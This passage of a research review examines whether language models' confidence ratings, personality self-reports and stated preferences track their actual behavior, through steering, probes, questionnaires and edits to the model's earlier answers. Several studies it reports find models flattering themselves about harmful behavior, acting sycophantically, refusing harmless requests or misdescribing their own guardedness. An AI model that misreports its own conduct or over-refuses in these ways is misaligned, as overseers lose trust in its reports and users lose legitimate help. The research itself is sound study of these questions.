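Phase 4 also gives a reason to doubt the interpretation of phase 3. Abstention correlated with phase 1 confidence at −0.69 and with the instructed threshold at 0.63. When the team instead measured confidence using the phase 4 probabilities, with option 5 available, the correlation with confidence strengthened to −0.91 and the correlation with the threshold fell to 0.11. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the phase 4 probabilities already reflect the decision, so they cannot be used to measure what led to it.

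The steering vector came from probabilities of the same kind, since it contrasted trials with a large and a small margin

m = (probability of the best answer) − (probability of abstaining),

with option 5 present. Gemma 3 always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when m was negative. In the high-margin trials, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining 0.12. In the low-margin trials the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, which means that Gemma 3 had come very close to abstaining. The vector therefore points from nearly abstaining to firmly answering. That it changes how often the model abstains is roughly what one would expect, whether or not it has anything to do with confidence.

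The mediation analysis has a similar problem. M₁ is the change in m that steering causes. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.37 and abstaining has 0.25, their averages without steering. The margin is 0.12. If steering lowers it by 0.15, it becomes −0.03 and the model abstains. The original margin plus M₁ determines whether the model abstains, so M₁ is part of the decision rather than an earlier step that leads to it. An analysis that included each question's original margin could predict almost every abstention from M₁. The share was only 67.1% because the regression left out the original margin, and without it, the same change in m led to abstention on some questions but not others.

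M₂ also depends on the outcome, since the team calculated it from curves fitted to the abstentions. Steering raised the probability of an answer whenever it lowered the probability of abstaining (a correlation of −0.89), but this is uninformative because the five probabilities have to add up to 1.

The way the vector was built did not guarantee that 50 trials would yield one that worked on hundreds of new questions, or that it would work best at layer 31, halfway through the model. Gemma 3 therefore has a general internal direction that controls whether it answers, well before the layer that produces the output. This direction could represent confidence or just a tendency to answer, and the accuracy figures don't settle which. Gemma 3 got 59.2% of its answers right under the strongest low-confidence steering, when it answered a third of the questions, and 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence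 steering, when it answered 93%. If it answered that first third the same way both times, it got about 51% of the additional questions right, so they were only somewhat harder for it.

A vector built from phase 1 would have allowed a better test, because the model could not abstain there. The team chose phase 2, reasoning that a steering vector should come from the context in which it will be used. That is common practice, but here it mixes confidence, the supposed cause, with abstention, its effect.

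### Verbal confidence as a separate predictor

The team also tested whether the models' ratings of their own answers helped predict abstention after controlling for log-probability confidence, difficulty and the other measures.

| Model | AUROC for right answers: verbal | AUROC for right answers: log-probability | Pseudo-R² for abstention: verbal | Pseudo-R² for abstention: log-probability | Pseudo-R² for abstention: both |
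|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.175 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Qwen | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

The ratings hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but they predicted abstention about as well as log-probability confidence did. Combining the two predicted it better than either alone. In phase 4 the ratings again improved the prediction, though only very slightly for DeepSeek. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that abstention depends on two partly separate signals, the strength of the evidence for an answer and the model's own evaluation of that answer.

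A single signal could produce the same pattern if both measures of it were imperfect. Suppose one internal state determines abstention, and each measure equals that state plus its own random error, which varies as much as the state does. Either measure alone would explain 50% of the variation in the state, and the two together would explain 67%, so each would add to the other. The measures would correlate at 0.5, not far above the 0.32 to 0.43 that the team found.

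Gemma 3's activations also suggest that both measures are incomplete. The team recorded the activations in phase 1, just before the model answered and when it had no option to abstain, and used them to predict both kinds of confidence. The same activations predicted phase 2 abstention well beyond what the two confidence measures could explain, with an AUROC of 0.77 for the part they left unexplained. It is unknown what this extra information represents, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge of which answers are right. The part of a correctness signal not captured by the two measures predicted abstention no better than chance.

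### Where a model forms its rating

If a rating and a decision to abstain have a common cause, researchers should be able to find the state that produces the rating. Kumaran and colleagues looked for it in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 and trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions about the rating scale and finally a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The model might work out the rating at the colon by looking back at the question and answer, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve the result later.

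Steering experiments supported the second account. The team built steering vectors from answers that Gemma 3 had rated "Almost certain" and answers it had rated "No chance". Adding these vectors at the line break changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25, while adding them at the colon changed it most in layers 30 to 35. Adding them at the token right after the line break had no effect.

In another test, the team replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other questions. With no usable answer to evaluate, Gemma 3 gave the lowest rating. Restoring the original activations only at the line break, in layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, whereas restoring them only at the next token recovered none.

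The team also blocked attention, the mechanism through which a model uses activations at earlier tokens, in a short prompt with few tokens between the answer and the colon. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its attention to the line break changed up to 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect earlier, in layers 22 to 28. This order suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

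This is probably the main route but not the only one. Most ratings stayed the same when the team blocked it, and with the full instructions, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect. The team thinks the information can also travel through the tokens in between. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers, information about confidence was spread across the written reasoning, and removing it only at the line break did not disrupt the ratings.

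The activations at the line break contain information about Gemma 3's ratings beyond how probable the answer was. Six measures of the answer's log-probability together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and the activations explained a further 38%.

Steering at the last token before the answer did not change the rating. The abstention study applied its vector at the corresponding point, just before the model chose an option, and abstention changed greatly. If one state at that point controlled both the rating and the decision, steering there should affect both. The two studies used different questions, prompts and vectors, so their results don't contradict each other, but they don't show whether the vector that made Gemma 3 abstain would also have made it say it was unsure. Steering the model while it answers and then asking for a rating could test this.

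A model's confidence rating can also fail to reflect information that the model has. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared three signals of whether Gemma 3 4B's answers were right. The model's stated confidence was the weakest, with an AUROC of only 0.554, while a probe of its last layer reached 0.805.

### Ratings that predict the decision better than the truth

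In phase 2 of the abstention study, models decided whether to abstain before giving an answer, but the state that a rating is based on forms after the answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran therefore had models answer a question before rating the answer in a separate exchange. In a third exchange, the model saw the question and its answer again, without the rating, and chose either to show the answer to a user or to abstain. The design follows the experiments in which rats waited for a reward, except that the rats gave no separate rating.

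For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated a decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

A confidence measure's gap is its AUROC for ranking answers the model keeps above answers it withholds, minus its AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones. For example, AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.58 give a gap of +0.16, which was the average for verbal confidence over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. For log-probability confidence, the average gap over 23 combinations was indistinguishable from zero. Four of the eight models reasoned before answering, and verbal confidence had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations of these models and question sets.

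A positive gap can arise even when a rating measures only the chance of being right. Suppose a model rates 100 answers at 90% and another 100 at 30%, and that 90 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. Its ratings are perfectly calibrated. If it withholds only the answers rated 30%, the ratings predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1. They predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.81, because some high-rated answers are wrong and some low-rated ones are right. The gap between the two is +0.19, larger than the average that Kumaran found.

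### The residual analysis

Kumaran recognized this problem and compared two accounts. In the first, a rating is a noisy measure of the strength of the evidence for an answer, and the model abstains when the rating falls below a threshold. In the second, the rating also reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, which is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

To choose between them, Kumaran used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the strength of the evidence. A regression predicted each rating from it, and the residual is the part of the rating that the regression could not predict:

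residual = V − (α + βL),

where V is the rating and L is log-probability confidence. In the four models that did not reason first, the residual still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64 over eight combinations of model and question set. It did not predict correctness, with a median of 0.49. When Kumaran did the reverse and removed the ratings from log-probability confidence, what was left predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). He concluded that the second account is right.

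The first account would also produce Kumaran's finding that the residual predicts the decision but not correctness. In that account as the paper describes it, the model abstains when the noisy rating is too low, so the noise affects the decision as well as the rating. Suppose two answers have equally strong evidence, and random noise raises one rating and lowers the other. The model is then more likely to withhold the second answer, though that answer is no more likely to be wrong. Kumaran expects that under this account the residual would be pure noise and would predict neither the decision nor correctness, which would be true if the noise affected only the rating.

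The analysis shows that ratings and decisions share a factor that has little to do with whether the answer is right. This factor could be a readiness to commit to an answer, or it could be an error in the model's estimate of its accuracy. For example, if a familiar name makes an answer seem more likely to be right than it is, the model will rate the answer highly and give it rather than abstain. A person who is overconfident about geography makes the same mistake, and we would still call their stated confidence an estimate of being right.

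Kumaran also repeated the experiment without the warning that some questions had no correct answer. GPT-4o's abstention rate on the SimpleQA questions fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap remained, so the cautious wording probably did not create it. This result does not distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken estimate, because the models had given their ratings earlier, in exchanges that did not mention abstention.

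For models that reason before answering, both the rating prompt and the decision prompt included the written reasoning. If a model had written that it was unsure, those words could have both lowered the rating and made the model abstain. The later decision could thus have depended on an earlier statement of doubt, though not on the rating. The other four models gave only a short answer, which left no room for such a statement.

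### Probes and steering in Gemma 4

Kumaran then looked at the activations of Gemma 4, a later open model from Google, at the token right after its answer. He used one probe to predict from them whether the answer was right, and another to predict whether the model would withhold it when a later prompt offered that choice. The AUROC was about 0.66 for correctness and 0.94 for the decision. Predicting the decision from all three confidence measures together (two kinds of rating and log-probability confidence) gave an AUROC about 0.12 lower than the decision probe's.

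The two probes relied on directions in the activations that were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity −0.01). Along the decision direction, the trials formed two clusters. The smaller one held 15.7% of trials, close to the 15.3% in which Gemma 4 withheld its answer. Kumaran takes this as a sign that the model had nearly decided whether to answer before the choice came up. The clusters are weaker evidence than the AUROC, because the probe selects whatever direction best separates the two groups.

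A probe at the last token of the question, before the answer options, predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68. The question alone therefore influenced whether Gemma 4 abstained, but most of the information about the decision appeared later.

For the steering experiment, Kumaran built one vector from the answers with the highest and lowest ratings, and another from those with the highest and lowest log-probability confidence. The two overlapped, so he removed the shared part from the first:

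v′ = v − (v · u)u,

where v is the vector from the ratings and u is the vector from log-probability confidence, scaled to a length of 1. In the layers he steered, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was between 0.35 and 0.48, so v′ kept at least 77% of the squared length of v.

Kumaran added v′ at the end of the decision prompt in 200 new trials. Steering toward low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more. Steering toward high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. The part of the log-probability vector that did not overlap with the ratings also changed abstention. He did not try this on Gemma 3, where the two vectors were too similar to separate (cosine similarity of about 0.8).

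This experiment avoids the main flaw in the earlier one. The vector came from ratings that Gemma 4 gave when it had no option to abstain, so the probability of abstaining was not used to build it. The vector still changed the decision to abstain, which is evidence that the state behind the ratings is linked to that decision. However, the vector may have worked through a tendency to stand by the answer rather than an estimate that the answer is right. Gemma 4 also tended to withhold the answers it rated low, so a vector built from those ratings would capture this tendency along with any estimate of being right.

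Kumaran attributes both the confidence report and the decision to abstain to a shared internal state, and does not take the result as evidence that reports control choices. The paper's claim is "not that the Phase 1 verbal confidence report itself causes the later abstention ...".

### Which causal structure the results favor

These experiments support a common cause inside the model better than the other three causal structures. In both studies, the model could not see its rating when it decided whether to abstain, so the written rating cannot explain the association. A visible rating could still affect the decision. To test that, experimenters must show, hide or change the model's earlier words.

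Cues in the prompt are a less likely explanation, but the studies don't rule them out. Difficulty and wording predicted abstention poorly, and Gemma 4's activations at the end of the question contained limited information about its decision. Cues in the answer options are harder to exclude. In the award question, a model might give "Golden Gate" a low rating and abstain because the name is odd for a prizewinner, without checking what it remembers about the award.

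It is unclear whether the common cause of the rating and the decision is uncertainty or a disposition to commit. Kumaran's results suggest a disposition, since the model's state after the answer predicts the decision much better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. But a poor estimate of accuracy that controls both the rating and the decision would produce the same pattern. Neither study has shown that the disposition produces the rating. Kumaran and his colleagues changed ratings by steering at the line break after the answer, and changed decisions by steering at the end of a later prompt, but they did not measure the effect of a single intervention on both.

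A single experiment could test whether a model's disposition to answer or abstain is separate from whatever produces its confidence rating. Researchers could build a vector from answers that received the same rating but led to different decisions about whether to answer, and add it to the model's activations right after it gives an answer. They could then ask for a rating in one copy of the conversation and a decision in another. If only the decision changed, the disposition would be separate. If both changed, they could raise the penalty for a wrong answer before the model gave its rating, and see whether the rating fell along with its willingness to answer.

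## Whether stated traits and preferences match behavior

Models also describe themselves in general terms, for example as cautious, agreeable or interested in philosophy. Researchers have compared these descriptions with behavior, often using questionnaires written for people. In most of these studies, the model fills in the questionnaire in one conversation and does the task in another, so its written answers cannot influence the task. The same is true of the confidence ratings in the abstention experiments.

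### Personality questionnaires

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models, ranging from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a questionnaire on self-regulation and the Big Five Inventory, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models also took text versions of psychological tests. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining from good cards and losing from bad ones. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a conflicting opinion from the user. Other tests measured stereotyping, how well calibrated the model's confidence was, and whether that confidence stayed the same on review.

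The team ran each model 27 times, varying the system prompt (its standing instructions) and the randomness of its output. They checked whether each trait predicted each behavior in the direction found in research on people. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so the answers had some relation to the behavior. But only 52% of the significant associations went in the human direction, close to the 50% expected by chance. Among all associations, the share in the human direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, the only model clearly above chance.

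The analysis examined variation within each model, which may have been small. Big Five scores varied 40% less in chat models than in the same models before chat training. If a model describes itself the same way every time, its answers cannot predict changes in its behavior. Checking whether traits and behavior are related in the same direction as in people is also an indirect test. A model that takes more risks when it reports more self-regulation is unlike people, but its answers still help predict its behavior.

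Assigning a persona creates much more variation. Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable or self-regulated and tested how well the questionnaire scores, or the behavior, revealed which runs had the persona. Leaving out the control variables, the equation was

logit P(persona) = α + βx,

where x is a score in standard deviations. For the agreeable persona, β was 3.6 to 4.4 for stated agreeableness, depending on the wording of the persona, and −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. One standard deviation more of stated agreeableness therefore multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by at least 37 (e^3.6), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by at most 1.4. The self-regulated persona likewise changed stated self-regulation but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

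The same instruction thus changed what models said about themselves far more clearly than what they did. This suggests that, at least in these tasks, their self-descriptions and behavior had largely separate causes. A model might also have expressed agreeableness in its tone without changing its moral judgments, as an agreeable person can be polite without changing their opinion.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched statements to behavior more closely. They rewrote 155 questionnaire items as statements about the advice a model gives, then created dilemmas in which one action fits a statement and another opposes it. In one dilemma, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, but all the people surveyed preferred to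 wait.

The team tested 25 models on 2,262 such dilemmas, sampling 20 replies to each. They compared advice with self-reports only on dilemmas where fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a model may have good reason to depart from its usual tendency when one action is clearly better. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

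These two results do not necessarily conflict. People were also divided on these dilemmas, so a model that recommends the impulsive action 55% of the time may still be fairly unimpulsive. There is stronger evidence of a mismatch in the models' rankings, since how they ranked on a self-reported trait often failed to predict how they ranked in the advice they gave. But the study only measured advice to a user, and a model might choose differently when acting itself.

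Questionnaires designed for people may also ask about the wrong traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) instead used 300 items about things chat models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. Contreras then grouped items whose scores rose and fell together into five traits. To measure behavior, he collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language models rated all of them.

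| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of LLM judges with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Even a perfect self-report would not correlate with the human ratings at 1, because the ratings are noisy. The highest correlation one could expect is

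r_max = √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings),

which is about 0.55 for verbosity and 0.78 for guardedness. The verbosity result is therefore fairly close to its maximum, although with only 25 models the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Noise cannot explain the result for guardedness. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

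The self-reports also depended on the type of question. Contreras used both direct statements and short scenarios to ask about the same tendencies, and the models' rankings on the two types were unrelated, with a mean correlation of −0.07. If no single self-description determines a model's answers to both types of question, it is hard to see how one could guide its behavior.

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behavior in concrete scenarios. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for rash action under strong negative emotion, which models often overstated. Behavior profiles from two halves of the scenarios correlated at 0.93, so unreliable behavior does not explain the gap. Taubenfeld and colleagues found the opposite error in their models, which reported little impulsiveness but recommended a good deal of it. Such gaps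 alone do not rule out that self-reports control behavior, because a model could overstate its rashness by 20 points every time and still act more rashly whenever it reports more.

### Specific intentions and shared conversations

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *The Personality Illusion*, questions whether the earlier paper was a fair test. Broad traits predict specific behavior poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. A trait such as caution is an average over many situations, whereas a choice in a card game also depends on that game. The Theory of Planned Behavior, an established theory in psychology, instead uses questions about a particular action in a particular setting, covering a person's intention, attitude to the action, perceived social pressure and sense of control. In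 people, stated intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation explained, which is about 22% for intentions and rarely more than about 4% for broad traits.

The team tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. They used a factorial design, testing all eight combinations of three two-option factors so that they could measure each factor's effect separately. The questionnaire covered either broad traits or specific intentions. The model did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a new one. Variation between runs came either from settings such as the system prompt or from 30 assigned personas.

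When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the strongest correlations between Big Five traits and risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty were only 0.06 to 0.07. Answers to the specific questions correlated much more strongly with behavior, but only some of the correlations held when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations.

| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations |
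|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations when the tasks were combined. The correlation for Qwen3-235B, the best performer in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The effect of putting the questionnaire and the behavioral test in the same conversation is clearest for sycophancy. Models gave fairly similar self-reports whether the two were together or separate (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behavior in one arrangement did not predict their behavior in the other (−0.02). Removing the questionnaire from the conversation therefore seems to have changed the behavior much more than the self-reports.

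The model's stated intention may have influenced its choice, but so may the questions, which were also in the conversation. One version of the questionnaire described relying on independent judgment, and the other described deferring when uncertain. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt whichever policy they had to evaluate, an effect known as priming. Reading about deference may have made a model more deferential regardless of how it answered. To separate these influences, an experimenter would have to keep the questions the same and change the answers.

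The negative correlations for implicit bias are harder to interpret. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations, which the team compares to people whose efforts to suppress bias backfire. The scoring may also contribute, because the team reversed the sign of the behavior score depending on which policy the questionnaire described. Suppose a model always has a bias of 0.5, which counts as −0.5 after questions about avoiding bias and +0.5 after questions about responding intuitively. If the model endorses avoiding bias more strongly than responding intuitively, the correlation will be negative even though its behavior is constant. The team reports that its main results held in an analysis of the differences between the two policies, so the scoring may not fully explain the negative correlations.

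The honesty result is the best candidate for a link that does not depend on the shared text. The team still treats it as provisional because its two honesty policies did not allow a clean comparison. One concerned calibrated confidence and the other keeping confidence stable, which are not opposites.

Personas again affected reports more than behavior. They made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of combinations of model and task. But they did not restore the correlation between self-reports and behavior in any model that had lost it, and for honesty the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The authors conclude that a shared internal state produces both reports and behavior, but they describe their results as correlational, not causal.

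### Preferences with costs and rewards

A stated preference is easier to test than a broad trait, because the experimenter can offer the preferred thing and then make the model give up more to get it. Researchers use such trade-offs to measure how much animals want something. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) adapted the idea for Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They first asked each model repeatedly what it would most like to discuss. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often chose consciousness, while Sonnet 3.7 leaned toward AI and creativity.

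Each model then explored a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. After previewing all the letters, the model could move between rooms and read any letters it chose.

In the cost condition, entering the preferred room cost 20 coins and the criticism room cost 2. In the reward condition, entering the preferred room earned 2 coins and the criticism room earned 20. Each of the other two rooms cost 10 coins in the cost condition and earned 10 in the reward condition. Each model had ten sessions per condition, and the table gives the average number of letters it read.

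| Model | Room | Free choice | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Preferred | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| | Criticism | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | Preferred | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| | Criticism | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Preferred | about 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| | Criticism | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Opus 4's choices matched its stated interests in all three conditions: free movement, costs, and rewards. Sonnet 4's choices clearly matched when movement was free, but its preference nearly disappeared when costs were added, partly because the model often got stuck in loops. Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference even without costs. With rewards, both Sonnet models read the most letters in the criticism room.

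The prices were a weak test of how strong the preferences were. Models started the cost condition with 200 coins, enough for ten visits to the preferred room, and could read as many letters as they liked on each visit. The coins had no stated use, so a model gave up little by spending them. A model that chose the criticism room for coins may also still have had the interest it stated, just as someone who prefers novels may read contracts for money. Models could earn coins without reading the letters, and Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 by repeatedly entering and leaving the criticism room.

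The models had stated their interests in separate conversations, but what they wrote during a session could have influenced their choices. In one session, Opus 4 wrote that it needed to resist accumulating coins, then read no more letters. Sonnet 4 sometimes said it would go to another room but kept reading where it was. Tagliabue and Dung did not alter such remarks to see whether the model's next move would change.

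Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to choose one of two tasks and start on it. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The researchers also let models write freely, then wrote questions that called for similar texts. Nearly every model preferred answering these questions to answering real ones from Quora. This broadly supports the finding that models choosing between tasks favor the topics they write about when left free.

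Some of the preferences are ones that a model might be unlikely to mention. The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, with an average effect of −310 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. Compared with an otherwise similar question, a model would choose such a question only about

1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) ≈ 14%

of the time. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues did not ask the models to describe these preferences, so the study cannot show whether their self-reports would have matched.

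A preference between options may also have no effect on how hard a model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings from these choices predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who did not know the promised outcome compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome. They preferred the entry for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

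The models could have done better work, because entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without one. The promised outcomes also had some effect, since entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with unsponsored entries when winning would fund something harmful. A model might still have a real preference but work equally hard for every acceptable cause, or doubt that the sponsor exists.

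Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on which behavior researchers measure. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, stated preferences predicted the models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the donation. Preferences may affect what a model recommends, or how long it keeps trying, without affecting how well it writes.

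### What a mismatch or a match implies

If a model's self-report strongly controlled its behavior, the behavior should change when the report does. A lasting mismatch between reliable measures of the two is therefore evidence against such control, unless another influence cancels the report's effect. This evidence applies only to the setting tested. A stated intention might affect behavior when the model can read it, even if it has no effect in a separate conversation. The sycophancy results don't rule this out.

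A model's correct prediction about itself may rest on general knowledge of how AI systems behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. In the sycophancy evaluation, the model estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback in each of several exam subjects. They then asked the same question about AI agents in general.

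| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Self-report from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Self-report after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI agents in general, and somewhat worse than other models' answers about themselves. Asking about the model itself did consistently make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviors, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

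A model can show self-knowledge only where its behavior differs from that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behavior is specific to it as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation with other models' average behavior and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the specific share is about 56%. The estimates ranged from about 4% for ability in different exam subjects to about 97% for agents' compliance with policies. A model that correctly predicts which subjects it will find hard has therefore shown little self-knowledge, because nearly all models find the same ones hard.

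In the two policy evaluations, self-reports based on the exact questions scored higher than the generic answers (0.11 versus −0.09, and 0.22 versus 0.02). Other models' answers about themselves did about as well (0.24 and 0.21), so the higher scores are not good evidence of self-knowledge.

Tagliabue and Dung's experiment has no control of this kind. One could offer Opus 4 a room with letters on its own stated interests and another with letters on Sonnet 3.7's. If Opus 4 showed no preference between them, we would learn little about it in particular from its stated interests.

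Even when a match between self-report and behavior is specific to one model, both could have a common cause. For example, training could make the model give short answers and also teach it to describe itself as concise.

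## Changing the model's own words in the conversation

The most direct way to find out whether a model's words affect its next choice is to change those words without changing anything before them. This is hard to do with people because they remember what they said, but a model's only record of an earlier answer is the text of the conversation, which the experimenter can edit.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

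In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) edited a language model's earlier answers to questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then received advice that supposedly came from a second language model, and gave a final answer. The team invented this adviser and controlled whether it agreed, disagreed or withheld its answer. They also set its stated accuracy at one of six levels from 50% to 100%. Gemma could see its own first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the team replaced it with "xx" and told the model so. Combining these two conditions with the three kinds of advice and six accuracies gave 36 versions of each of 2,000 questions.

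The table shows how often Gemma's final answer differed from its first one.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Withheld | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | almost 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The cleanest comparison is the one with no advice, where the model gets no new information between its two answers. When its first answer was hidden, random sampling and the slightly different prompt still changed about one answer in eight. When the first answer was visible, the model never changed it in 12,000 trials. Its confidence in that answer, measured from log-probabilities, was also about 0.21 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when the answer was hidden.

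Other models also changed their answers less often when they could see them, but for GPT-4o this effect nearly disappeared when the adviser disagreed. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its hidden answers and 0.7% of its visible ones. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 87.9% of the hidden answers and 83.8% of the visible ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, changed its answer in 42.6% of trials with the answer hidden and 18.1% with it shown, averaged over all kinds of advice.

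To test whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer without rereading the question, the team asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma corrected the false answer in 74.5% of trials but changed its real answer in 8.8%, so it was not just copying. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, although in some of those trials the adviser also supported that answer.

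The team also considered whether anything written in the conversation outweighs knowledge the model has to recall. They listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, so all the relevant information was in the text. The effect remained, with a change-of-mind rate of 33.2% when the answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.

In the most relevant control, the prompt said that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 31.3% of trials when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown, so showing it no longer had a statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models favor their own answers, not just any answer they see.

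That conclusion is a little too strong, because the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown and invited Gemma to change that model's answer. Gemma may have ignored the answer because it came from an unproven source. A better control would include the same statement about accuracy in both versions and change only the name of the speaker. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) also found that models favored their earlier choices more when they saw themselves as in control, but the bias depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

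The study shows that a model's earlier words can change its later choice. It does not show whether words about the model itself can do this, because "My answer is b" is a claim about a city's latitude and not a self-report in the sense that a stated confidence or preference is.

### Editing written reasoning

Most experiments that edit a model's words have also changed statements about the task. The usual tests date from 2023, when Tamera Lanham and colleagues edited and truncated a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* adapts these tests, replacing all of the reasoning with "..." or adding a mistake that implies the opposite answer.

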